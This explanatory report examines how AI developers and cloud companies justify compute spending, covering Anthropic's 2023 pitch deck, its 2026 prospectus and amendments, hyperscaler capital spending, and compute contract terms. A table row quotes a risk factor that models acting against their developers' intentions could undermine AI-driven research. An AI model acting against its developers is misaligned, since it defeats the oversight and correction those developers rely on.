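AI companies make much the same case for compute to investors as Altman and Friar made to the general public, but the wording depends on who is reading and who could sue. In a private pitch, a founder can predict that more compute will put the company too far ahead for rivals to catch up. Before selling shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus, where it usually expresses the same belief by stating that it needs a great deal of compute, and gives reasons why it may not get enough or may not profit from it.

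### Private pitches

In spring 2023 Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck and reported in April that the company planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best AI of the day, at a cost of about $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic told investors that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

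The deck put the training compute at around 10^25 operations, about 17 times what Gopher had used in 2021. That increase would cut the loss by 13% if the 2020 formula still held at that scale. Nobody has a formula for converting a 13% cut in loss into a tenfold gain in capability. Capability has no agreed unit either, so investors couldn't have checked the claim of "ten times as capable" even after the model came out.

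The prediction about catching up doesn't follow from scaling laws. If anything, scaling laws favour followers, since each further gain costs the leader more. A permanent lead would need something else to sustain it, such as profits from the best model paying for the next one, or models good enough to speed up research on their successors. TechCrunch quoted only a few lines, and reporters pick striking ones, so the full deck may have been more cautious than the quotes suggest.

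Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote for a wider audience in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays from June 2024. Its central chart showed "effective compute", which counts both larger training runs and more efficient methods. Aschenbrenner's best guess was that effective compute would grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, roughly as much as it had grown between GPT-2 and GPT-4. *Situational Awareness* compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another such jump could produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Aschenbrenner wrote that accepting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

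The straight lines cover only part of the argument. By the 2020 formula, 100,000 times the compute lowers the loss by 44%. Aschenbrenner chose the school-grade labels himself, and he judged rather than measured the last step, from student to researcher. His essay did discuss what could bend the line, above all a shortage of training text. That discussion was similar to a risk factor in a prospectus, though no law required him to include it.

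*Situational Awareness* offered nothing for sale, but a note about the author mentioned a new investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. By August 2025 the firm managed more than $1.5 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Anyone the essay persuaded was a natural client, since it predicted that money would go into chips, power and eventually a trillion-dollar data centre. Aschenbrenner therefore stood to gain if other people believed the forecast, though that doesn't make it insincere, because someone who believed it would also want to invest on it.

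### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic made its case under much stricter rules in 2026, when it prepared an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported on a draft prospectus that leaked in September, in *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*. Anthropic released the public version on October 26 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the form American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before an IPO.

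The attractions and the warnings often concern the same facts. In the table below, the compute passages come from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), and the revenue passages come from IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The passages on AI agents and AI research come from Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

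| Subject | Attraction | Warning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Frontier models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" | "The market for compute is intensely competitive", and suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" | Forlini |
| Revenue | $16.3 billion in six months, up 1,300% in a year | "We cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all" | IANS |
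| AI agents | Millions of AI collaborators handling assignments that last for weeks | Human reviewers may not keep pace, and insurance may not cover the liabilities | Franzen |
| AI research | Models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do the research | Models acting against their developers' intentions "could undermine that work" | Nolan |

In the sentence about compute, the company says it needs compute but doesn't promise a return on it. That need includes running models as well as training them, so the sentence would stay true even if extra compute stopped improving the models, as long as customers kept using them. The warnings beside it are about failing to obtain compute. An investor worried about diminishing returns would instead fear that the compute arrives on schedule and the models improve less than expected.

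A related fear is that compute gets more expensive as a company grows. In *The hidden threat in Anthropic's prospectus* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), the columnist Jason Bloomberg counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages and finds none that explicitly names diseconomies of scale, where the average cost per unit rises as output grows. Cloud companies' costs per server fell as they expanded, and Bloomberg thinks investors wrongly expect the same of AI. A developer could face rising unit costs without the diminishing returns in a scaling law, or the reverse.

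Anthropic's boldest claim in the 2023 deck was that nobody would catch the winners. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies the core business plan in the prospectus as "closing the loop", or getting AI to build better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Both documents assume that an early lead compounds, but the deck used this as a reason to invest, while the prospectus discloses that Anthropic might lose the race.

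Anthropic gave the general public another version of the idea in June 2026. *When AI builds itself* says that the company's growing use of AI to develop AI, "given enough compute", points to a system that can design its own successor. It adds that this is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. This version presents society's institutions, rather than competitors, as the ones in danger of being left behind.

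### The November amendment

The accounts in Anthropic's October filing ended in June. Marcus (2026) wanted to see whether demand had weakened in recent months, and in *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1* he warned buyers to beware of omissions. Mowshowitz thought it unrealistic to expect full accounts of the required standard only 26 days after the latest quarter ended, and predicted that the next amendment would include them. Anthropic included them in its *S-1/A-1*, filed on November 2, more than two weeks before it priced the shares.

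Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments". Mowshowitz notes that in October Bloomberg had reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the same quarter. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, and under standard accounting rules the margin was about −3%.

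Three days after Jason Bloomberg's column, Anthropic disclosed a case of rising unit costs, although in the discussion of its results. Forlini calculates from the October filing that the company earned a little over $2 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter. Anthropic told investors it was working to improve this ratio. If compute cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, as Epoch AI estimates, the company earned only about $1.70 per dollar of compute. The two sources may count costs differently, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

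Believers and sceptics can both use the explanation. A company that pays a premium for compute presumably has customers waiting, which supports the view that capacity limits revenue. But extra revenue is worth less when the customers cost more to serve, and Anthropic's wording implies that the remedy is to sign more multi-year contracts, on top of existing ones totalling about $895 billion.

In the amendment, Anthropic also warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of internal safety rules. On November 10, in a further amendment, it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models" rather than what it had observed from current ones. Faster progress is a risk for the company because it brings extra safety obligations, but the company's growth story also depends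 on it. In the LessWrong post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) reproduces progress charts from Anthropic's investor presentations and cautions that a company about to go public gains by projecting acceleration.

### Companies that sell computing capacity

Suppliers of compute can profit from other companies' belief in scaling without arguing for it themselves. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. According to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for access to its Colossus data centres. The payments could total $45 billion if Anthropic wants the capacity for three years, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. At any moment, only about three months of payments are certain, or $3.75 billion, which is 8% of the total.

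The data-centre company CoreWeave went public in March 2025. Its prospectus cited a forecast that the market for AI infrastructure would grow from $79 billion in 2023 to $399 billion in 2028. CoreWeave's own revenue had risen more than eightfold in 2024, to $1.9 billion. In the risk factors, the company warned that its recent growth might not continue and disclosed that one customer, Microsoft, had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue.

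This warning is more informative than the general caution about growth because it identifies whose decision matters. Even with no change in the technology, CoreWeave could miss the forecast if Microsoft's managers became less convinced that they needed more compute. Investors were wary of the offering, and CoreWeave priced its shares at $40 after seeking $47 to $55.

### How liability shapes the wording

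American fraud rules apply to private pitches, but an investor who sues generally has to prove that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A sincere forecast that turns out to be wrong isn't fraud, so founders have a lot of room to be optimistic.

Investors in a public offering have much less to prove under the Securities Act of 1933. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, or leaves out a material fact needed to keep it from misleading, people who bought the shares can sue without proving intent. The company can't defend itself by showing that it took care, though its directors and the banks selling the shares can. Damages can't exceed the offering price, which caps them at $93.5 billion for the 1.127 billion shares that Anthropic eventually sold at $83, though any likely award would be far smaller.

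If Anthropic had put its 2023 prediction in the prospectus and a rival had then caught up, shareholders' lawyers would have asked what evidence the company had for it. Adding "we believe" to the prediction would have helped only a little. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. Stating that frontier models depend on enormous quantities of compute carries almost none of this legal risk.

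Listed companies have more freedom to make predictions than companies going public. Since 1995 a "safe harbour" has protected a listed company's forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if the company labels them as forward-looking and adds meaningful cautions, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Congress excluded IPOs from this protection, presumably because buyers of a new issue have the least history to check a forecast against.

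Companies going public therefore rely on an older, judge-made doctrine, under which specific warnings alongside a forecast can keep it from being misleading. Vague warnings carry little weight, so lawyers have a reason to write long, detailed ones. The protection also fails if a company presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Courts have allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet and Facebook over risk factors of that kind, and the danger of a similar suit may explain why Anthropic updated its wording on accelerated progress within eight days.

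The law also restricts what a company says before it files publicly. When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft in June, it gave only the bare facts of the proposed offering, citing the SEC rule that permits such notices. After the public filing, executives may promote the shares to investors in a series of presentations called a roadshow. In Anthropic's roadshow video, quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". The opening condition makes this claim very hard to disprove.

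The SEC does not vouch for the contents of a prospectus. Anthropic had to print on the cover of its prospectus that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

### Candour or legal protection

The length of Anthropic's warnings is some evidence of candour. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing and 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Few companies tell prospective shareholders that their technology could endanger humanity, or that insurers may be unable to cover the damage. The openness may even hurt Anthropic, which warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*.

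But those public statements also left Anthropic little choice about including the warnings. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the company had left the subject out of its prospectus, a shareholder's lawyer could have quoted its chief executive to show that it had omitted something material. The warnings may be sincere, but after those statements the company would have had to include them even if it didn't believe them.

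Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, calls documents of this type mostly repetitious boilerplate but insists that some parts matter. He thinks Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes nearly the opposite complaint from the company's critics, who accuse it of "doom marketing", or talking about danger to advertise how powerful its product is. A warning that AI is speeding up AI research could both disclose a danger and advertise the product, since a shareholder may find it alarming and still want to own the company.

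A warning is more informative the less likely a company without the problem would be to print it. Investors learn almost nothing from the statement that revenue may not keep growing, because nearly every fast-growing company includes one. The warnings about the premium on short-term compute and CoreWeave's dependence on Microsoft are much more useful. An equally informative warning about scaling would compare how much recent models improved with how much more they cost to train, so that investors could estimate the same for the next model.

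The warnings didn't put buyers off. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but announced a price of $83 on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that this valued the company at $1.5 trillion despite worries about an AI bubble. The shares rose on their first day of trading, and the initial sale of $81.3 billion beat SpaceX's record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. On November 20 Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed, along with a separate private placement. The banks had taken up their full option on extra shares, which brought the offering's total to $93.5 billion. About $91.6 billion of that went to the company before fees, and the rest went to existing shareholders. The company's proceeds equaled roughly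 a tenth of what it had committed to spend.

The high price doesn't show whether investors weighed the risks and accepted them or skipped the risk section. CoreWeave's weak share sale suggests that buyers sometimes hold back, although the general market mood in March 2025 may have mattered more than anything in its prospectus. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, the safe harbour will cover the forecasts it gives with its quarterly results, so its executives can speak more freely about what they expect from the next generation of compute.

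## How listed companies explain their capital spending

Executives of listed companies explain their capital spending every three months, when they report results and take analysts' questions on a conference call. Since 2024, analysts have repeatedly asked Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta why this spending is rising so fast. Executives answer that models get better with more compute, that customers already want more capacity than the company has, or that a company that builds too little will fall behind. Each answer depends on different evidence. A slowdown in model progress would weaken the first but might leave demand intact, and idle data centres wouldn't settle whether a company would fall behind if only its rivals kept building.

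### Spending and cash in 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table compares this with their free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) and with the 2026 spending plans they gave early in the year and in October.

| | Capex, third quarter, $bn | Change on the year | Free cash flow, third quarter, $bn | 2026 plan in January, $bn | 2026 plan in October, $bn |
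|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | about −33 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | −9.1 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about +30% | positive | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | −2.1 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210.2 | +84% | | about 640 | 720–740 |

*Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives Alphabet's cash figure, and *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Meta's. Amazon's has to be calculated, because its results releases highlight a twelve-month total. That total was an outflow of $7.6 billion in June (Amazon, 2026) and $42.4 billion in September (Amazon, 2026), a difference of $34.8 billion. The 2025 quarter that dropped out of the total had been slightly positive, so the outflow for the latest quarter was about $33 billion.

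FactSet (2026) attributes part of the growth in planned spending to higher component prices, especially for memory chips, rather than to more equipment. Total planned spending fell slightly between July and October because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion. Microsoft made the cut because its suppliers delivered capacity late, so it doesn't suggest doubts about AI. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, notes that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter after forecasting more than $50 billion.

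Amazon and Alphabet say they will spend significantly more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four could together spend a trillion dollars. The research firm TrendForce expects nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese firms, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce has raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%.

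The companies remain very profitable because accountants spread the cost of a chip over several years, even though the companies pay for it upfront. But Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at five large firms was growing about 70% a year, while operating cash flow was growing about 23%. On those trends, Alphabet's capital spending would exceed its operating cash flow around the first quarter of 2027, and Meta's would around the third. Both happened earlier, in the second quarter of 2026 for Alphabet and the third for Meta, partly because of one-off costs. Alphabet paid a European fine and built up a stock of its own chips for sale, and Meta paid billions in legal settlements.

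A company that can't cover its capital spending from operations has to justify that spending to lenders and shareholders as well as its own board. Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026) reports that Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that investors had tacitly agreed to reward lavish AI spending as long as revenue kept rising, and that this agreement was breaking down. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% the day after its October results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026), even though its cloud revenue had doubled.

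### 2024: larger models and the risk of underinvesting

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the scaling argument most plainly on the company's call of July 31, 2024. He said that Llama 4, Meta's next model, would probably need almost ten times the compute of Llama 3, and that later models would need even more. On this argument, the size of the next training run determined how much to build. By the 2020 formula, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11%, but Zuckerberg didn't say how much Meta would earn from that improvement. He added that he would "rather risk building capacity before it is needed rather than too late".

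Eight days earlier, Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, had used the argument about falling behind. He told analysts that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", and said Alphabet could use any excess infrastructure elsewhere in the company. His argument depends only on the belief that investing too little would do more harm than investing too much, so it doesn't require a forecast of AI revenue.

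Late in 2024, Satya Nadella of Microsoft called himself "a big believer in scaling laws" in an interview quoted in RCR Wireless' *The three AI scaling laws and what they mean for AI infrastructure*. He also warned that exponential growth gets harder to sustain, because training across ever larger clusters of chips is a difficult engineering problem. Microsoft was already telling analysts that demand for its AI services exceeded its capacity. But the most prominent explanations for capital spending that year were about future models and the danger of investing too late, because AI revenue was still small compared with the spending.

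### 2025: three scaling laws and sold-out capacity

Nvidia sells the hyperscalers most of their AI chips. In January 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience at the CES trade show that two more scaling laws had "now emerged" in addition to the original one for pretraining. One covers post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, and the other covers test-time scaling, or longer reasoning before each answer. Nvidia therefore counts three scaling laws, while RCR Wireless counts five because it divides the original one into model size, data and compute.

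The new laws had much less evidence to support them than the old one. The main public evidence for test-time scaling was a few months old and consisted largely of OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model. Huang also had an obvious interest in the scaling laws, which he told the audience were "driving enormous demand for NVIDIA computing". Some of the techniques that RCR Wireless lists under post-training, such as compressing a large model into a small one, reduce the compute needed to run a model.

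Test-time scaling changed the financial argument for capital spending. A developer can budget for a training run without knowing how many customers it will have, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every query, so any forecast of the compute it needs depends partly on expected sales.

The three companies that sell cloud computing increasingly talked about sales. In February 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), didn't buy equipment without "significant signals of demand". Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion that year, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025). In October Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said of the company's long shortage of capacity, "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not." The same week Pichai opened his remarks by saying AI was "driving real business results across the company" (Google,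 2025).

Meta sold no cloud computing and had no queue of customers to cite, so Zuckerberg appealed to the fear of being late. In a podcast interview in September 2025 he said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived sooner than expected, he argued, a company that was late would miss the most important technology of its time. On Meta's October call he argued for building early, to be "prepared for the most optimistic cases". If progress was slower, he said, Meta could use the extra compute in its existing business and, at worst, stop adding more for a while.

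A company's line of business seems to affect its reasons for capital spending as much as the state of the evidence does. Meta and Microsoft saw the same progress in AI in 2025, but Microsoft could justify its spending by citing waiting customers, while Meta had to rely on benefits it expected later.

### 2026: demand for agents

By 2026, current demand had become the main reason all three cloud sellers gave for their capital spending. In February, when Amazon announced plans to spend about $200 billion, Jassy cited "strong demand for our existing offerings" together with opportunities in AI, chips, robots and satellites. In July, Alphabet's executives stressed that they were short of capacity, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet's AI capex problem grows* (2026). On the October call, Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that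 "customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026).

The demand is increasingly for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision and use far more compute than a chatbot answering a question. Nadella said in October that agents create "business-funded demand", because what customers spend depends on the value of the work (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results include a division called "Agents and Infra", with revenue of $76.8 billion. That figure includes subscriptions to Microsoft 365, the company's office software, so the name reflects how Microsoft wants investors to see the business more than how much agents earn. Fitzgerald, who keeps a half-joking tally of how often executives mention superintelligence, found no mentions on Amazon's or Alphabet's October calls.

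The sales figures support the executives. AWS revenue was growing by 24% a year when Amazon announced its 2026 plan and by 39% in the third quarter. Microsoft's Azure cloud grew by 48% and Google Cloud by 103%. At least for now, these companies are selling what they build, and only a severe slowdown in model progress would leave much of their present capacity idle.

Strong sales today are weaker evidence for the next round of spending, because customers are using chips that the companies ordered some time ago. Much of the current budget is for capacity that will open later and has to earn money for years. Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment, about 65% of its technical spending in the quarter, generally last six years. Revenue can also grow more slowly than usage. Amazon reports that the number of tokens processed by Bedrock, its service for running AI models, rose nearly 17-fold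 in a year, while Fortune 500 companies' spending on it rose nearly sevenfold. If those companies are typical of Bedrock's customers, which Amazon doesn't say, revenue per token fell by almost 60%.

Some of this demand also comes from companies that fear falling behind. Between its July and October results, Amazon signed new AWS agreements with Meta and OpenAI, among others. On its earnings call, Amazon counts sales to either company as current demand, although the buyer may be betting on future models. The same is true of part of the order backlogs, including Microsoft's, which stood at $677 billion in September.

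Meta still has the hardest case to make. When Zuckerberg was asked in April 2026 about the return on its spending, he called it "a very technical question", according to The Next Web (2026). By October Meta was more specific, saying that its Muse models are costly to run but that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That would make them profitable once they bring in revenue at scale.

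### Learning from evidence, or an argument that nothing can refute

In little more than two years, the technical reason companies gave for building changed from training larger models to three kinds of scaling, and then to running agents for customers. Each reason can be tested. A new model whose loss was well above the fitted curve would count against pretraining, and longer reasoning that stopped improving answers would count against test-time scaling. Empty capacity would count against the agent argument, as would customers using more tokens but refusing to pay more in total. But if executives adopt a new reason whenever an old one weakens, no single result can count against the spending.

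The charitable interpretation is that the companies changed their explanation in response to evidence. Reasoning models did improve quickly after 2024, and agents did bring in revenue, so it would have been odd to keep talking only about pretraining. If this is right, the new explanation should appear after the evidence for it, and the spending should change in kind as well as in size, with less going into giant training clusters and more into serving customers. Executives should be able to name a result that would make them build less. A company that sees disappointing demand should cut its plans even if its rivals don't.

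If executives decided to spend first and found reasons afterward, we would expect spending to rise whatever the news. They would treat a shortage of capacity as a reason to build more, and a surplus as a head start on future demand. They would justify spending on cheaper models because people will use them more, and on expensive ones because they need more chips. They would cut their plans only when suppliers delivered late or investors refused to fund them.

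The record so far fits parts of both accounts. Cloud revenue has grown, as we would expect if companies were learning, and Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that Meta would slow down if superintelligence took longer than hoped, though he set no date. But Jassy described AI as perhaps a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity in October 2024, when Amazon was spending about $83 billion a year, and used almost the same words in October 2026 to defend $220 billion, a description that could justify almost any sum. The only cut to a 2026 plan between July and October came from late deliveries. Demand was strong throughout, however, so even a company that followed the evidence closely would have had little reason to cut, and evidence from 2026 doesn't distinguish the two accounts very well.

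A bad year would be more informative, and Jassy has made a forecast that AWS could miss. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would take annualised revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion by late 2028. If growth fell to 20% and Amazon reduced its spending plans, that would be good evidence that demand had been the real reason for them. If Amazon raised its plans again and gave a new reason, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. Jassy also forecasts that AWS will reach a trillion dollars of revenue in five to ten years, but this is a far less useful test because the growth required after 2028 ranges from about 40% a year at the early end to about 14% at the late end.

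### Why companies may build even when they expect low returns

Pichai's and Zuckerberg's fear of underinvesting can be rational even for a company that expects to lose money on AI. Suppose two firms each earn $100 billion from their existing businesses over some period. Building AI capacity costs $40 billion and brings in $20 billion of new income, so as a project it loses half the money. But a firm that holds back while its rival builds loses $60 billion of existing profit as customers leave. The rival captures only $10 billion of that, and the rest goes to other firms or to customers through lower prices. In $ billion, the firms earn:

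| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | Firm 100, rival 100 | Firm 40, rival 90 |
| **Firm builds** | Firm 90, rival 40 | Firm 80, rival 80 |

If the rival holds back, the firm gets 100 by holding back too and 90 by building. If the rival builds, the firm gets 80 by building and 40 by holding back. Both would be better off if neither built, but each will build if it expects the other to. Neither firm in this example is mistaken about the returns or trying to save face over past spending.

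Diminishing returns hardly affect the decision to build. If the new income fell from $20 billion to nothing, a firm whose rival was building would still earn $60 billion by building and $40 billion by holding back. Its executives could therefore accept all the evidence of diminishing returns and still leave the budget unchanged. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether they had accepted the evidence or refused to look at it.

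In this example, building in response to a rival makes sense only if holding back would cost the company more than the project's net loss of $20 billion. If holding back cost just $10 billion, the company would earn $90 billion by waiting and $80 billion by building. Pichai and Zuckerberg assert that the cost of falling behind would be large, but they haven't published an estimate.

Some evidence suggests that falling behind on a model may hurt companies less than they fear. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in 2025, yet Meta's revenue rose 26% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Meta was spending heavily on AI for its advertising system throughout, so its experience shows that a company can survive having a weak model, not that it can survive having too few chips. Amazon's Jassy said on a conference call that he expects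 six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two or three years, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. If so, falling behind with any one model should matter less. He still argued on the call that Amazon must invest to keep its lead, presumably because a cloud company that runs out of capacity can lose customers whichever model they prefer.

A firm's decision to build also depends on how much it could gain by building alone. If it captured the whole $60 billion that its rival lost, it would earn $140 billion by building while the rival held back, and it would build regardless of what the rival did. With the smaller gain in the table, each firm builds mainly because it expects the other to, so if one visibly paused, the other might too. The companies can't safely agree to pause, since competition law forbids rivals to coordinate their investment. But they publish their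 plans every quarter, so each would learn within three months if another had stopped.

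## How compute contracts turn a forecast into an obligation

Once a company signs a compute contract, it can't change the terms on its own the way it can revise a capital spending plan at the next earnings call. AI developers sign for capacity years before they know what it will earn, because data centres take that long to build. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that too little capacity would send Anthropic's customers to competitors, while too much could leave it unable to pay. He said the company plans around a low-growth case near the tenth percentile, which means it expects to do better about nine times in ten. If growth falls below that case, the contracts determine who bears the loss.

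### One block of chips, from forecast to loan

Suppose a lab forecasts in 2026 that it will need a block of chips from 2028, and agrees to pay a provider $4 billion a year for five years. If the contract is take-or-pay, the lab owes the $20 billion whether or not it uses the chips. Before anyone has ordered a chip, the provider can report $20 billion of remaining performance obligations, the contracted sales that companies usually call their backlog.

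The provider then adds the contract, which rests on the lab's forecast, to its backlog and uses it to get a loan. The chips cost $10 billion, and the provider borrows $8 billion of that at 8%, to be repaid in equal parts over five years. The chips and the lab's payments secure the loan. If power, staff and rent cost $1 billion a year and interest totals $1.9 billion over the five years, the provider earns about $3.1 billion on the $2 billion of its own money. CoreWeave helped to popularise such loans in 2023, when it raised $2.3 billion against Nvidia chips.

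If the lab loses confidence before the provider has ordered anything, they can often renegotiate cheaply. Once the chips are running, the lab's shareholders bear the loss under a take-or-pay contract. If the lab can cancel the contract and does, the provider has to find another tenant. If the new rent is too low to cover the debt, the provider loses its $2 billion before the lender loses anything.

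A lab that goes bankrupt stops paying under either contract, and the provider becomes one creditor among many. Take-or-pay protects a provider from a customer that needs less compute, but much less from one that goes bankrupt. In *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner (2026) notes that Anthropic's suppliers have a right to payment but no guarantee that Anthropic will have the money.

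### What Anthropic must pay for

Anthropic is the best public case because its prospectus describes many of its contracts' terms. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) lists $730 billion of contracts for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. Public documents don't disclose whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its total.

Anthropic's firmest spending commitments are to three cloud companies that also own shares in it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimums as $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by mid-2033. Spread evenly, they come to about $34 billion a year. The Google and Amazon contracts include a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. Anthropic can end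 any of the three agreements if the supplier fails to fix a serious breach, but not because customer demand is weak.

Under the Microsoft contract, capacity arrives in separate blocks called tranches, and Anthropic can cancel any tranche that Microsoft fails to deliver. Late construction can therefore let a lab shrink its commitment, though the lab can't choose when that happens.

Anthropic keeps more control through Anthropic Direct, its plan to run leased chips in dedicated data centres. The company secures sites early but waits to commit to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain" (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). This works much like an option, a right to buy without a duty to, because Anthropic pays for the sites, which take longest to arrange, and delays the decision on the chips, which are the expensive part. The buildings still outlast the chips. Anthropic's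 contracts run for between one and 20 years, and one of the longest is for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site owned by TeraWulf (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments come with termination rights or depend on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining finance or permits. For example, a commitment of about $34.9 billion to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on its site. These conditions mostly protect Anthropic from paying for capacity that nobody builds.

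### The 90-day exit from the SpaceX contracts

The terms in SpaceX's June prospectus, which let either side leave on 90 days' notice after an initial three months, have since changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares them with the terms Anthropic filed in October, after the companies had amended their agreements and added new ones. The price at full delivery rose from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion, and the maximum total rose from about $45 billion to $120.5 billion.

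The 90-day clause still applies, but neither side can use it until the non-cancellable periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. With the notice period added, the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. Even if Anthropic paid the full $3.1 billion a month from October 2026 until the end of May, it would owe about $25 billion, or a fifth of the $120.5 billion maximum. Reports that add the maximum to Anthropic's obligations are therefore mostly counting money it may never have to pay.

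The exit protects each company against a different change in the market. If demand for AI falls, Anthropic can stop paying. If compute becomes scarcer, SpaceX can take the chips back and rent them to someone else for more, or use them for its own models. Elon Musk wrote in May that the short term was "our request, not Anthropic's", so SpaceX presumably thought a shortage was more likely than a glut.

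### Why the published totals differ

Newspapers and analysts have published very different totals for Anthropic's commitments, although most of them worked from versions of the same filing.

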